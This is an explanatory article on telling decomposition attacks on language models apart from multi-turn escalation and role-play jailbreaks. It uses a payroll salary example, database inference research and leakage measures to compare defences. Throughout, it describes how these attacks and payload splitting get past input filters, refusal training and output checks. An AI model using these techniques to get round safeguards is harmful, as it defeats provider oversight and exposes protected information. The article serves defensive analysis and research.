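# Telling decomposition attacks apart from multi-turn escalation and role-play jailbreaks, and choosing defences for each

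## The three kinds of attack and the safeguards they meet

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, like help with making weapons or malicious software. People try to get around these refusals in two broad ways. One is a *jailbreak*, an interaction that gets a model to produce an answer its safeguards should have stopped. Two common forms are escalation, which works up to the refused answer in small steps, and role-play, which asks for it inside a fiction. The other is a *decomposition attack*, which splits a harmful task into smaller, permissible requests, or *subqueries*, and combines the answers outside the model. The model never gives a forbidden answer, so a defence built to catch forbidden answers may miss the attack.

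### Turns, sessions and accounts

A turn is a user's message and the model's reply. A conversation is a series of turns in which the model receives the earlier text again with each new message, so its reply can depend on everything before it. A session is the stretch of use that the service records as one unit. In a chat window, that is usually a single conversation, while a program that calls the model automatically may open thousands of sessions in a day. An account is the identity under which someone opens sessions. One person can hold several accounts, and a whole office can share one. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds its analysis on this mismatch, distinguishing the requests that a service can link to one another from the requests whose answers reach the same person or group.

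A safeguard's *observation scope* is how much of this traffic it has access to at once. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 multi-turn attack methods, distinguishes scopes of one turn, one full session, and several linked sessions. A *stateless safeguard* judges the current request or conversation and keeps no record of others. (Sun and colleagues use the word more strictly, for a safeguard that decides from the current request alone.) The alternative, *stateful aggregation*, is judging a request together with earlier ones from the same session or account, or from a group of accounts.

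### The safeguards, in the order a request meets them

The first is an input filter, which checks the message before the main model answers. It is usually a classifier, a model trained to sort text into allowed and disallowed. OpenAI describes a simple version for its image tool, in which a monitor checks all input text and images and blocks generation if any of them violate policy. A filter can also be used to steer the reply instead of blocking it. When a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the standing text that precedes the conversation.

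If the message gets through, the next safeguard is *refusal training*, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor, including over longer interactions. It also describes a refusal boundary that the company can tighten for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Such a refusal is no longer purely stateless, because it depends on a judgement about the user made elsewhere.

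The next safeguard is the *output check*, a separate classifier that reads the model's answer and can withhold it. Some designs judge the answer together with the question that led to it, as the exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) does. Computing overhead has been a serious obstacle, but the same paper reports a later design that cuts it more than fortyfold. Delay is another obstacle. Sun and colleagues point out that a check that waits for the finished text holds up the reply, while a check that runs as the text appears on the user's screen cannot take back what the user has read.

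The last safeguard works more slowly, with providers monitoring accounts over time for patterns of violations and warning users or suspending or banning their accounts. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals in that period and overturned 42,000 bans. The total covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions, so it is not a count of attackers. The figures do show that account-level enforcement is routine and that some bans are mistaken. In September 2026 OpenAI described its protection against the misuse of models for hacking as a stack of trained refusals, classifiers and offline detection, and said that it had improved its handling of context from across conversations.

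### One salary, three attacks

Suppose a company gives its staff a language-model assistant connected to the payroll records. The assistant may report average pay for groups but must not reveal what any one employee earns. Ana works in a team of five and earns 60,000. When a colleague asks the assistant outright for her salary, it declines.

In an *escalation*, the colleague moves a single conversation by small steps from harmless questions to the refused answer. The first question might be about how the company sets pay, the next about what Ana's grade involves, and the one after that about her last review, with each follow-up building on the previous reply, until the assistant states the figure. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) calls this pattern Crescendo. The paper stresses that the attacker relies on the model's earlier replies and that the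 individual messages look innocuous. It compares the pattern to the "foot-in-the-door" tactic in psychology, where someone who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one.

A *role-play jailbreak* asks for the refused answer inside a fiction or through an assumed character. Here the colleague asks for a short scene in which an invented payroll clerk reads aloud the real number from Ana's payslip. Unlike escalation, this needs no long conversation. The "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which gave the model a character free of its usual rules, are the familiar early case. Russinovich and colleagues place them among attacks that often take only one message.

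In the decomposition attack, the colleague asks two questions that the rules permit. The colleague first asks for the average pay of the five-person team, and the assistant answers 52,000. The colleague then asks for the average for the four members other than Ana, and the assistant answers 50,000. Five times 52,000 is 260,000 and four times 50,000 is 200,000, so Ana's pay is 60,000. The colleague does the subtraction on paper, so the assistant never states her pay.

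In the escalation and in the role-play, Ana's salary appears at some point in an answer, and an output check with access to the payroll could recognise it there and withhold it, clerk or no clerk. In the decomposition both answers comply with the rule. A flawless judge of single answers would pass them both, so improving the judge does not help. Sun and colleagues draw the line in the same place: decomposition differs from a jailbreak because no individual answer need be prohibited. (Later theory turned this into two formally different adversaries.)

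A wider observation scope might help. If both questions arrive in one conversation, a safeguard that reads the whole conversation can do the subtraction too. If they arrive in different weeks, the safeguard needs a record of the account's earlier activity. If a friend asks the second question, the safeguard needs some reason to connect the two accounts.

Honest people also ask the second question, so forbidding it, though simpler, would block them too. A manager who wants to know whether the team's pay lags the market may leave out its highest earner, and someone planning the budget for the months after Ana leaves needs exactly the average pay of the four who stay. Sun and colleagues call such a request a *matched control*: a benign request for the same capability as an attack subquery. The share of matched controls that a defence blocks measures how much it hinders honest users. To estimate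 this, they gathered 11,393 matched controls alongside 91 harmful tasks.

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Li and colleagues sort attacks by how the attacker organises a harmful intention over time, and they let one method carry several labels. Their dialogue escalation category therefore includes some methods that split a task into harmless-looking subqueries within one conversation, while "session-splitting" covers those that spread the parts over isolated sessions. That is a reasonable way to study attackers, whose campaigns can mix the kinds. For choosing a defence, it is more useful to ask whether a refused answer ever appears, because an output check can work only if one does.

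### The database precedent

The salary puzzle is much older than language models. Statistical databases are meant to supply totals and averages about groups while keeping each person's record confidential, and by the 1970s computer scientists knew those two aims were hard to reconcile. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) begins with nearly the same case. A department has one female professor, and anyone who learns the total salary of all professors and the total for the men can find hers by subtraction. The paper calls this the inference problem.

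Refusing questions about very small groups does not secure individual records, as Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979). Their example is a database of twelve people that answers no question about fewer than two of them or more than ten. The questioner knows that one employee, Dodd, is the only woman who is a professor of computer science. The database will give the total salary of the five women, $90,000, and of the four who are not computer science professors, $75,000, because both groups are large enough. The difference is Dodd's salary, $15,000. The general method, which they call a tracker, adds other people to a group that is too small until the database will answer, and then subtracts the total for the added people. It works on almost every database. They concluded that size limits strict enough to be a serious obstacle make the database useless for statistics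 and still do not secure the records.

The next idea was to keep a history of queries. *Secure Databases* (1979) observed that access controls, which regulate who may open which data, "have no notion of a history of information already given out". Denning and Schlorer divided restrictions on queries into "memoryless" controls and "audit-based" ones that keep a record of earlier queries, which is close to the present distinction between stateless and stateful safeguards. One audit-based control refused any query that shared too many records with an earlier one. It stopped trackers, but Denning and Schlorer dismissed it as having no practical interest because ordinary research needs overlapping totals (everyone, then men, then women). A finer method recorded everything that anyone could deduce from past answers and refused a query only if it would expose one person's exact value. This was feasible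 for small databases but did not prevent approximate disclosure. Dwork, in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, later added that auditing queries against their history is computationally infeasible in general, and that a refusal can itself reveal information.

Dwork's own solution, differential privacy, adds carefully measured random noise to the answers so that no result depends much on any one person's record. It is hard to see how that would work for a page of instructions or a program, where a small error may make no difference to an attacker or may spoil the answer for everybody. The finer audit does not carry over easily either, because it uses linear algebra to work out what a set of totals reveals. No such calculation exists for answers in prose, so a monitor has to judge what the pieces would add up to.

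### Mosaic prompts

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) brought the idea to language models in *LLM Censorship*. They describe a "mosaic prompt" attack, in which a user collects permissible answers in separate contexts and combines them into something impermissible. They write the impermissible text as w = S({e₁, …, eₙ}), where the e's are the permissible parts and S is the structure that combines them. For Ana's salary, the parts are the two averages and S is the subtraction. Their own examples are malicious programs built from functions that all have ordinary uses. A mechanism that checks one text at a time can guarantee only that each text is permissible, because it does not check the other parts or the structure along with it.

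The paper's second argument is about single answers. If a model can re-encode its answer in a form that only the user knows how to reverse, a checker given only the output cannot tell an innocent text from a disguised forbidden one, and the provider's only consistent policies are to permit everything or nothing. This worst-case result assumes that the model can carry out any such transformation reliably, which Glukhov and colleagues concede the models of 2023 often could not do. From both arguments, they conclude that censorship, their word for any rule a provider imposes on inputs or outputs, is a computer security problem that better classifiers alone will not solve. They recommend standard security tools, such as access controls and user monitoring, which are meant to reduce risk rather than eliminate it.

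Mosaic prompts also require the attacker to know the structure S and which parts to ask for. In an extreme case described by Glukhov and colleagues, an attacker learns nothing from a model that will output single letters, because anyone who can put the letters in the right order already knows the text. The attack's practical danger therefore depends on the task, and they say it needs to be assessed case by case.

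They did not analyse safeguards that look across many inputs and outputs, and said only that mosaic prompts would still get past them. Sun and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that a monitor can stop an attacker's task if it correctly groups all the requests belonging to that task, and that the difficulty starts when the grouping goes wrong. If they are right, decomposition needs a different defence from escalation and role-play, but one that can work. The first question is whether each kind of attack does need its own defence, and the second is how well each defence works once its wrongful refusals are counted against it.

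## What counts as success: a forbidden answer or a forbidden inference

One colleague tricks the payroll assistant into stating Ana's salary, and another works it out from two averages. Both learn the salary, but only the first makes the assistant break its rule. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) define these two kinds of attacker. A *security adversary* succeeds if the model produces an output in a forbidden set. An *inferential adversary* succeeds by becoming more confident in a forbidden conclusion, whatever the model outputs. People who use jailbreaks are security adversaries, and people who use decomposition attacks are inferential adversaries.

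Each request q has a set T of forbidden outputs. The security adversary scores 1 if the answer is in T and 0 otherwise, and the model is secure only if no request scores 1. The definition assumes both sides know what T contains, so anyone can check an answer by looking at it. In the payroll case, T contains every text that states what Ana earns. An output check is an attempt to work out the score before the answer reaches the user.

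The definition of an inferential adversary starts with a question the attacker wants answered and a set of forbidden answers, which would be dangerous to know. The attacker assigns each possible answer a probability before the attack and revises it after k exchanges with the model. The attacker tries to choose k queries that raise the probability of a forbidden answer as much as possible. The definition does not depend on whether any single output is acceptable.

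### Measuring what the attacker has learned

Glukhov and colleagues call their measure *impermissible information leakage*. It compares the attacker's belief in the correct forbidden answer, meaning the probability the attacker gives it, before and after the attack:

leakage = belief after × ln(belief after ÷ belief before)

With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits). Suppose the colleague begins with ten equally likely figures for Ana's salary, so that the true one, 60,000, has a probability of 0.10. The average for the whole team raises the colleague's belief in that figure only to 0.12, because the other four salaries could account for the average. The leakage is 0.12 × ln(1.2), or about 0.02 nats. Suppose the average for the other four, taken alone, has the same effect. With both averages, the colleague can work out Ana's salary by subtraction, but the assistant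 may have rounded its figures, so suppose the belief rises to 0.90. The leakage is now 0.90 × ln(9), or about 1.98 nats, some ninety times the leakage from either answer alone.

The measure multiplies the logarithm by the final belief to separate large gains in knowledge from trivial ones. The logarithm alone gives the same value to a rise from 0.10 to 0.90 as to a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, although in the second case the attacker still knows almost nothing. After the multiplication, the two cases score 1.98 and 0.02. The measure also ignores growing confidence in answers that are not forbidden. If the colleague becomes certain that Ana earns 45,000, that is no problem for the provider, but it would count as a leak under mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another.

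The result depends on what the asker already believed. A colleague who was already 85% sure of Ana's salary and becomes 90% sure after seeing the same two averages scores only 0.05. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) identifies a related weakness in older measures of leakage from a single run. Those measures use the attacker's belief to predict what the attacker will do, but also treat it as the true odds of each secret, which can make the less safe system look safer. Glukhov and colleagues make their guarantees depend less on any one run or attacker by averaging over the answers a model might give and taking the worst case over a set of starting beliefs.

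A successful jailbreak usually leaks information too. If the assistant states Ana's salary outright, the colleague's belief goes from 0.10 to nearly 1, a leakage of about 2.3 nats. *Bits Leaked per Query* applies an information measure to jailbreaks and shows that an attacker who learns I bits per query about a target needs at least log(1/ε)/I queries to reduce the chance of error to ε. The amount of leakage therefore does not distinguish the two kinds of attack. A decomposition attack differs in that it raises the attacker's belief without producing any forbidden output. A jailbreak can also produce a forbidden-looking text that is wrong and teaches the attacker nothing.

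Some inferential attacks do not split up a task. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them to protect it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then trained decoders to guess the number from the models' replies to harmless, unrelated prompts. In the best configurations, the decoders recovered every two-digit secret from two of the models and 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6, though they did no better than chance on four-digit secrets from two other models. The number never appears in the replies, so a judge that searches the text for it misses the leak.

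Belief is an awkward measure of success when the attacker wants a working program or a plan, which has no single correct version. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the yes-or-no test to the combined result. In their definition, a composer, which can be a person or another model, turns the separate answers into one output, and the attack succeeds if that output is in the forbidden set. They also found that a refusal does not always end the attack. GPT-5.2 refused 1.8% of subqueries outright and 19.2% in part, and the partial refusals could still contain fragments useful to the composer.

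### Why a limit on each answer is not enough

To stop an inferential adversary, a provider has to limit how much its answers reveal in combination. Glukhov and colleagues call this *information censorship*. It requires that the expected leakage over k exchanges not exceed a limit, ε, whatever queries the attacker chooses and whichever of the specified starting beliefs the attacker holds.

Checking every possible set of k queries is hopeless, so they asked how far a limit on single answers would go. They assumed that the attacker uses separate conversations and that the safeguard therefore cannot take earlier answers into account. If each answer alone leaks at most ε, their composition theorem gives

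total leakage ≤ kε + D

The term D measures dependence between the answers. It is the sum, over every answer after the first, of how much the earlier answers would help someone *who already knew the secret* to predict that answer.

In the payroll example, if the figures are read as expected values, the two single-answer leakages add up to about 0.04 nats and the total leakage is 1.98 nats, so D accounts for at least 1.9 nats, or about 98% of the total. D is this large because someone who knows Ana's salary still doesn't know what the other four earn. They cannot predict either average with confidence, but once they hear one, they can calculate the other exactly.

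The per-answer part can be zero. Suppose salaries are in whole thousands and the colleague wants only the last digit of Ana's, which is 0 because she earns 60. The assistant will give the last digit of the team's total and the last digit of the total for the other four. If the colleague considers all ten digits equally likely for the other four, whatever Ana earns, then neither answer alone changes the colleague's beliefs about her digit. Subtracting the second answer from the first gives her digit with certainty. The colleague's belief in the correct digit rises from 0.10 to 1, and the leakage is ln(10), about 2.3 nats, all of it in D. A provider could therefore set the leakage limit for each answer at zero, meet it every time, and still give away the secret.

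Glukhov and colleagues remark that D vanishes if the model's outputs are deterministic or independent once the secret is known. They suggest that this could hold where there is a single true value and every output is a deterministic function of it. It doesn't hold for the two averages, even though Ana's salary has one true value and the assistant calculates both averages exactly, because they also depend on the four other salaries, which tie them together. The remark does apply to questions that Ana's salary settles by itself, such as whether she earns more than 50,000 or more than 70,000. A limit on each answer can work for those questions, because each answer visibly reveals something about her.

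The theorem adapts a result from *Pufferfish Privacy* (Nuradha and Goldfeld, 2022), which states the condition more exactly. Pufferfish privacy generalises differential privacy by letting the designer choose which facts are secret. In one of the paper's examples, a company wants to publish average salaries without revealing how many employees got a raise. In the original result, the extra term is zero when the secret and the public information together determine the entire database. The payroll would meet that condition if the other four salaries were public, and a single answer, the team's average, would then reveal Ana's salary.

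Nuradha and Goldfeld also show that the extra term stays small when each answer has few possible values. Two yes-or-no answers can add at most ln(2), about 0.69 nats, but a page of prose has far too many possible values for that bound to help. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) proves that the limits do add up safely if each answer satisfies a strict enough form of differential privacy, but this again requires adding noise, which is difficult with instructions or code.

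### What the guarantee costs honest users

Glukhov and colleagues describe a safeguard that meets a limit on single answers. It uses *randomised response*, a technique for protecting people who answer sensitive surveys. The safeguard passes on the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty reply. The provider sets t by dividing the limit ε by the most any single answer could be expected to leak, up to a maximum of 1. If the worst answer leaks 2 nats and the limit is 0.1, then t is 0.05. If empty replies are useless, honest users keep only 5% of the model's usefulness on every request the safeguard covers.

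This is a poor trade-off, and in the payroll example it does not even keep Ana's information safe. Suppose ordinary refusals already stop direct questions about Ana, so that the worst remaining answer leaks 0.02 nats. With a limit of 0.02, t is 1, and the safeguard lets both averages through. To keep the expected leakage from the two averages together to 0.1 nats, it would have to pass each one only about 22% of the time, refusing nearly four in five of the managers and budget planners who ask the same questions. The colleague could also keep asking until both answers came through. The theorem accounts for this by counting every repeat as another exchange, but a provider can do that only if it can tell that the repeats come from the same person.

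A second theorem covers every safeguard of this type. It sets a ceiling on how much an honest user can learn from an answer:

honest user's gain ≤ ε + the smallest value, over all forbidden questions and attackers' starting beliefs, of (H + P)

H is how uncertain the answer to the honest user's question would remain if the forbidden answer were known. P is how much the reply moves the attacker towards conclusions that are not forbidden. A payroll officer who needs to confirm Ana's salary wants exactly what is forbidden, so H is zero, and unless P is large the officer can learn little more than ε. The budget planner wants the average for the other four, which Ana's salary barely helps to predict, so H is large and the ceiling may be too high to limit what the planner can learn.

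The theorem proves a loss only for people with a legitimate need for the forbidden knowledge or something close to it. This is narrower than Glukhov and colleagues' conclusion that proper defences will inevitably leave honest users worse off. For matched controls like the planner's question, the theorem need not prove any loss, and the size of any loss depends on the safeguard. But because the smallest value sets the ceiling, each topic a provider adds to the forbidden list either lowers the ceiling or leaves it unchanged.

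### The 2024 experiment

In their October 2024 preprint, Glukhov and colleagues applied the new measure to multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They kept only the 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged as unsafe. The target was Llama 3.1 70B, a refusal-trained model. Llama Guard checked its inputs and outputs, and a second classifier screened for jailbreaks. The attackers were two much smaller models. For each question, the researchers recorded an attacking model's stated belief in each option before and after it sent the target up to six subqueries, in two rounds of three.

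The comparison attack was PAIR, an automated jailbreak in which an attacking model keeps rewriting a single prompt until the target answers it. PAIR had the same limit of six exchanges. The table gives the average leakage, with its standard error, and the average number of classifier flags per attack.

| Attack | Attacking model | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack (biology / chemistry) |
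|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Mistral 7B | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Decomposition | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| PAIR | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

For scale, an attacker who starts with an even guess among four options and ends 80% sure of the right one scores 0.93. Decomposition leaked more in all four comparisons, although with Mistral on chemistry the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.32). It also set off far fewer flags than PAIR with the same attacking model. The number of flags also depended on the attacking model. In biology, PAIR with Llama drew fewer flags than decomposition with Mistral.

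Glukhov and colleagues suggest that PAIR did worse because its prompt must both get past the filters and obtain a clear answer to a question they reject, and these aims conflict. A decomposition attack can gain a little from every exchange. In the conference version, Glukhov and colleagues (2025) reported a larger experiment with 744 questions, four target models and three attacking models, and decomposition again did better than PAIR on average. One of the targets had undergone unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Unlearning cut that model's score on the biology questions from 82% to 44%, but decomposition still did better than PAIR against it.

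These results are now mainly of historical interest, since all the models date from 2024 and stronger ones have been tested since. The test was also easier than real misuse. The attacker only had to pick the right option from a list, and the experts behind WMDP did not consider its questions explicitly dangerous. The attacks often failed because subqueries left out information that the target needed or merely repeated the original question. There may be no useful way to split a question about a single fact, such as a toxic dose.

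A jailbreak method can fail by the security adversary's standard and still succeed by the inferential one, as happened with one biology question. Mistral first gave the right option a probability of 10%, and after three subqueries it gave 98.5%. PAIR, which was designed as a jailbreak, also raised the probability, to 80%. It succeeded only by the inferential standard, because the reply from which the attacker learned the answer had passed as safe.

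### Attacks that split the prompt or the conversation

Several jailbreaks look like decomposition because they also split something into pieces. In payload splitting, the attacker breaks up the harmful words of a request so that an input filter does not recognise them, and the model puts them back together. Glukhov and colleagues count both payload splitting and escalation as jailbreaks because the model itself ends up producing the forbidden text. An output check could catch that text however the request reached the model.

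Payload splitting and decomposition attacks can be told apart by where the pieces are joined. In payload splitting, the model joins the parts of the request and then answers the whole, while in a decomposition attack the attacker joins answers that were each acceptable.

This argument shows that an output check has something to find, but not that the check will find it. Glukhov and colleagues say only that such checks "could greatly limit" these attacks. The conference version also blurs the boundary by saying that decomposition attacks use separate conversations, while escalations seek a forbidden output, or a forbidden combination of outputs, within one. By that description, a colleague who asks for both averages in one chat might count as a jailbreaker. It seems better to separate the kind of attack from the number of conversations it uses. Using one chat makes the colleague's attack easier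 to notice, but it is a decomposition attack either way, because each answer was permissible and the colleague did the subtraction on paper.

### When the provider moves the line

The distinction between a forbidden answer and a forbidden inference assumes that someone has decided what is forbidden, and that decision can change. Suppose the company adds a rule that the assistant must not give a team's average with one member left out. The colleague's second question now asks for a forbidden answer, and getting it takes a jailbreak. In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues defined permitted texts as those that satisfy whatever constraints a provider chooses. The distinction can therefore seem to be an arbitrary result of policy.

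Whether an attack counts as a decomposition depends on the policy, but a provider cannot remove the problem by rewriting the policy. The new rule blocks honest users and still leaves the colleague free to look for other pairs of groups that differ only by Ana. Forbidding every such pair would cover the attack, but nobody could apply that rule to one answer without knowing which others the colleague already had. Changing the policy does not remove the difference between rules that a safeguard can apply to an answer by itself and rules that require a record of earlier answers.

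For the same reason, researchers need to settle the policy before they sort attacks. Sun and colleagues admit a task to their collection only if the service refuses the direct request under a rule that stays the same throughout, which excludes tasks that were never forbidden. The attacker's own model must also be unable to do the task alone, which excludes attacks that did not need the service. Finally, that model must be able to split the task into requests that a stateless classifier should allow, none of which is enough without the others.

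Even under a fixed policy, judges differ on which subqueries are permissible. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks split into parts, used three safety classifiers that had no role in building it to check each part separately. They labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the parts benign, so by their standards about 3% were harmful on their own. An attack that depends on getting an answer to one of those parts is partly a jailbreak, and a stateless safeguard might stop it.

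## Tests that sort an attack into one kind or the other

An analyst at a provider starts with a transcript or log, often incomplete, and rarely knows the attacker or the plan. Asking five questions in order helps the analyst work out whether an attack took place and, if so, which kind. The table gives the usual answers.

| Question | Escalation | Role-play jailbreak | Decomposition attack |
|---|---|---|---|
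| Is any released answer forbidden when read alone? | Yes, usually the last | Yes, inside the fiction | No |
| Would the model answer each request in a fresh conversation? | Usually not the decisive one | Often, because the request carries its fiction with it | Yes |
| Does a later request rely on the model's own earlier replies? | Often, but not always | Seldom, and there may be only one request | No, though the attacker may use them to choose the next subquery |
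| Where do the answers come together? | In the conversation | There is nothing to combine | Outside the model |
| What observation scope would reveal the aim? | One session | Usually one turn | One session if it holds every subquery, otherwise several linked sessions |

A forbidden answer is enough to identify a jailbreak. The other questions help distinguish escalation from role-play and determine what a defence would have to examine.

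### Is any released answer forbidden when read alone?

If so, somebody jailbroke the model, whatever else they did. In the payroll case, the analyst looks for Ana's salary in the model's answers. These include anything the model produces for the user, including files it writes and actions it takes in other software, such as sending an email. An analyst who reads only the chat window can miss a forbidden answer in a file.

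Finding that every answer was permitted is not enough to identify a decomposition attack, because the same is true of nearly all honest use and of failed jailbreaks. The two payroll averages are the same text whether a curious colleague or a budget planner asked for them. To call them an attack, the analyst needs a reason to think that someone wanted the information they reveal when combined.

Judges also disagree about which answers are forbidden. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assembled 10,389 scripted jailbreak dialogues and ran them against five models. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model, the safety classifier Llama Guard counted 83% of the dialogues as successful at the first attempt, while GPT-4o-mini counted 27%. Human reviewers of a sample agreed with Llama Guard on 77% of that model's answers and with GPT-4o-mini on 13%. But Llama Guard also flagged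 60% of the answers that the reviewers thought harmless. It seems wise to have a person check doubtful answers against the written policy before going further.

### Would the model answer each request in a fresh conversation?

To tell the attacks apart, the analyst can send each logged request to the same model again without the earlier text. If the model refuses the decisive request or cannot interpret it, the request depended on the earlier turns and the attack was an escalation. A role-play request may well succeed again, because the fiction is part of the request. The subqueries of a decomposition attack also succeed, because the rules permit them.

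*Magnet* (2026) compared three ways of delivering the same requests: all in one turn, over several turns of one conversation, and with each part sent to a new agent. (An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using software tools.) It tested nine models in two scenarios, with 20 runs of each combination. Refusals made up a smaller share of failed attacks over several turns than in one turn, and a smaller share still with separate agents. This would be expected if the parts are permissible and a model refuses only when it receives enough of them together. Attacks using separate agents still succeeded only 37.4% of the time on average, so avoiding a refusal did not guarantee a useful result.

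Song and colleagues report that prompts which seem benign in a single turn become effective jailbreaks in dialogue. They compared their dialogues with single prompts that another attack tool had written for the same harmful aims. The dialogues succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single prompts did worst, six-turn dialogues raised the success rate by up to 44.8%. The experiment shows that a dialogue can obtain what a lone prompt often cannot, but because the researchers did not send the turns of each dialogue separately, it doesn't show that each message was harmless by itself.

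The analyst should replay each request several times and record how often the model answers, because a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. As judged by GPT-4o-mini, 48% of the MultiBreak dialogues succeeded against Qwen3-8B on the first attempt, and 86% succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The replays should also use the settings that applied to the original user, since a provider may have tightened refusals for a flagged account.

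### Does a later request rely on the model's own earlier replies?

In Crescendo, the escalation method that Russinovich and colleagues described, each message builds on the target model's last reply. Such reliance on the target's replies suggests escalation, but an attack without it can still be escalation. *SEMA* (2026) trains an attacking model to write a whole multi-turn plan without seeing any of the target's replies. The MultiBreak dialogues are scripted in the same way.

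Many jailbreaks that people carried out over several turns also work without the model's replies, and even as a single prompt. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 537 conversations in which human testers had jailbroken a model. They combined the testers' messages from each conversation into one prompt and left out the model's replies, a method they call M2S (multi-turn to single-turn). Across four models, the single prompts succeeded in 70.6% to 95.9% of cases, compared with 67.0% to 88.5% for the original conversations.

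That comparison favours the single prompts, because Ha and colleagues tried three layouts of each and kept the best result. Individually, the layouts succeeded in between 68.2% and 85.8% of cases on GPT-4o, against 71.5% for the conversations, and on Llama 3 70B all three did worse than the conversations. Some tactics, such as asking the model to carry on from a refusal, seemed to depend on a real exchange. But the same jailbreak can take ten turns or one, so the number of turns does not distinguish one kind of attack from the other.

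If the replies are often unnecessary, something else may make long jailbreaks work. Li and colleagues considered whether a long conversation weakens a model's safeguards whatever it contains, or whether the order of the requests matters. Their survey distinguishes four ways to organise a harmful intention. An attacker can escalate a dialogue, split a task over sessions, refine a strategy from turn to turn, or branch into several related conversations and use what each reveals to steer the others. Li and colleagues tested only dialogue escalation and strategy refinement, because they found no suitable implementations of the other two.

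In one experiment, four models received 100 harmful requests in three ways: directly, with up to ten rephrased retries after a refusal, and through gradual escalation. The success rates were 12%, 18% and 71% on GPT-4o, and 5%, 9% and 44% on Llama 3.3 70B. Retrying added two to six percentage points on each of the four models, far less than escalation did.

Another experiment tested seven older open models with a fixed number of preparatory questions. The questions either rose steadily in harmfulness, stayed at a low level, or came in a mixed order. The attack succeeded against Llama 3 in 82% of cases with rising questions, 46% with low-level questions and 48% with a mixed order. But low-level questions worked just as well as rising ones on two other models, and a mixed order worked just as well as a rising one on a third.

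Li and colleagues conclude that organised intent matters more than matched increases in context length or query count. I would say, a little more weakly, that order adds something on many models and a great deal on some. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that one multi-turn method may beat another because of better prompts, a better policy for choosing the next move, or a larger search budget. Matching the number of turns controls for the budget, at least roughly, but does not rule out differences in the prompts.

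The M2S result fits this, because a collapsed prompt keeps the attacker's messages in their original order. Together, the two studies suggest that an analyst can learn a lot by reading only the user's messages in a transcript, from first to last.

Replies still help the attacker choose what to ask next. When Li and colleagues replaced a fixed plan with an attacking model that picked from several plans and reasoned over the whole conversation, success on GPT-4o rose from 54% to 82%. Decomposition attackers can also learn as they go. In the 2024 experiment by Glukhov and colleagues, the attacking model sent three subqueries and then another three. The analyst should therefore ask whether *the model* needed its earlier reply to answer the later request. If the colleague hears the team's average and then decides to ask about the other four, the assistant can answer the new question without any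 memory of the old one.

### Where do the answers come together?

In an escalation, the model draws on the conversation and produces the forbidden answer itself. In a decomposition attack, as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes it, the attacker splits the task, collects the target model's answers, and uses them to perform the original task.

The provider's log covers only the middle step. It doesn't show the colleague turning the two payroll averages into totals and subtracting one from the other. An analyst can note only that nobody asked the assistant to do this, which is weak evidence because the budget planner doesn't ask for the subtraction either.

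One more request can change the kind of attack. Suppose the colleague has both averages and asks the assistant to calculate the difference between the totals. The assistant now either refuses or states Ana's salary, which an output check could detect. The training data for the detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) include similar conversations, in which a harmless discussion ends with a request to rework the earlier text into something harmful. Such a conversation may look like decomposition until its last turn, but it is a jailbreak if the model complies.

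Agents can also combine material through stored files, as in one attack that Li and colleagues survey. The parts may then come from separate sessions but still be combined on a system the provider can inspect. The provider can check the final product if its own model assembles it, but not if the attacker downloads the parts and assembles them elsewhere.

### What observation scope would reveal the aim?

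This question helps more with choosing a defence than with naming the attack, because the colleague's two payroll questions are a decomposition attack whether they come in one session or two.

Li and colleagues surveyed 45 attack methods and recorded the narrowest scope that would expose the harmful intent of each. By their coding, one turn is enough for six methods, and a full session is enough for 28. The remaining 11 require several linked conversations, but only three of those split a task across isolated sessions. The other eight are branching attacks, which explore related conversations to find one that works. A successful branch ends in a forbidden answer, so an attack that requires looking across several conversations is not necessarily a decomposition attack.

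Identifying an attack's aim can also require more context than stopping it. An analyst may have to read a whole session to see where an escalation was heading, but an output check might catch the last answer without reading the rest.

These assignments involve some judgement. Two reviewers independently agreed on the categories for 40 of the 45 methods and settled the other five by discussion. The experiments left out branching and session-splitting, so the claim that those attacks require linked sessions rests on an analysis of how they work, not on tests of a monitor.

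### Three borderline cases

Payload splitting inside one prompt is the easiest case to classify. It is a jailbreak because the model joins the parts itself and gives a forbidden answer, and an analyst can find everything needed to classify it in that one turn.

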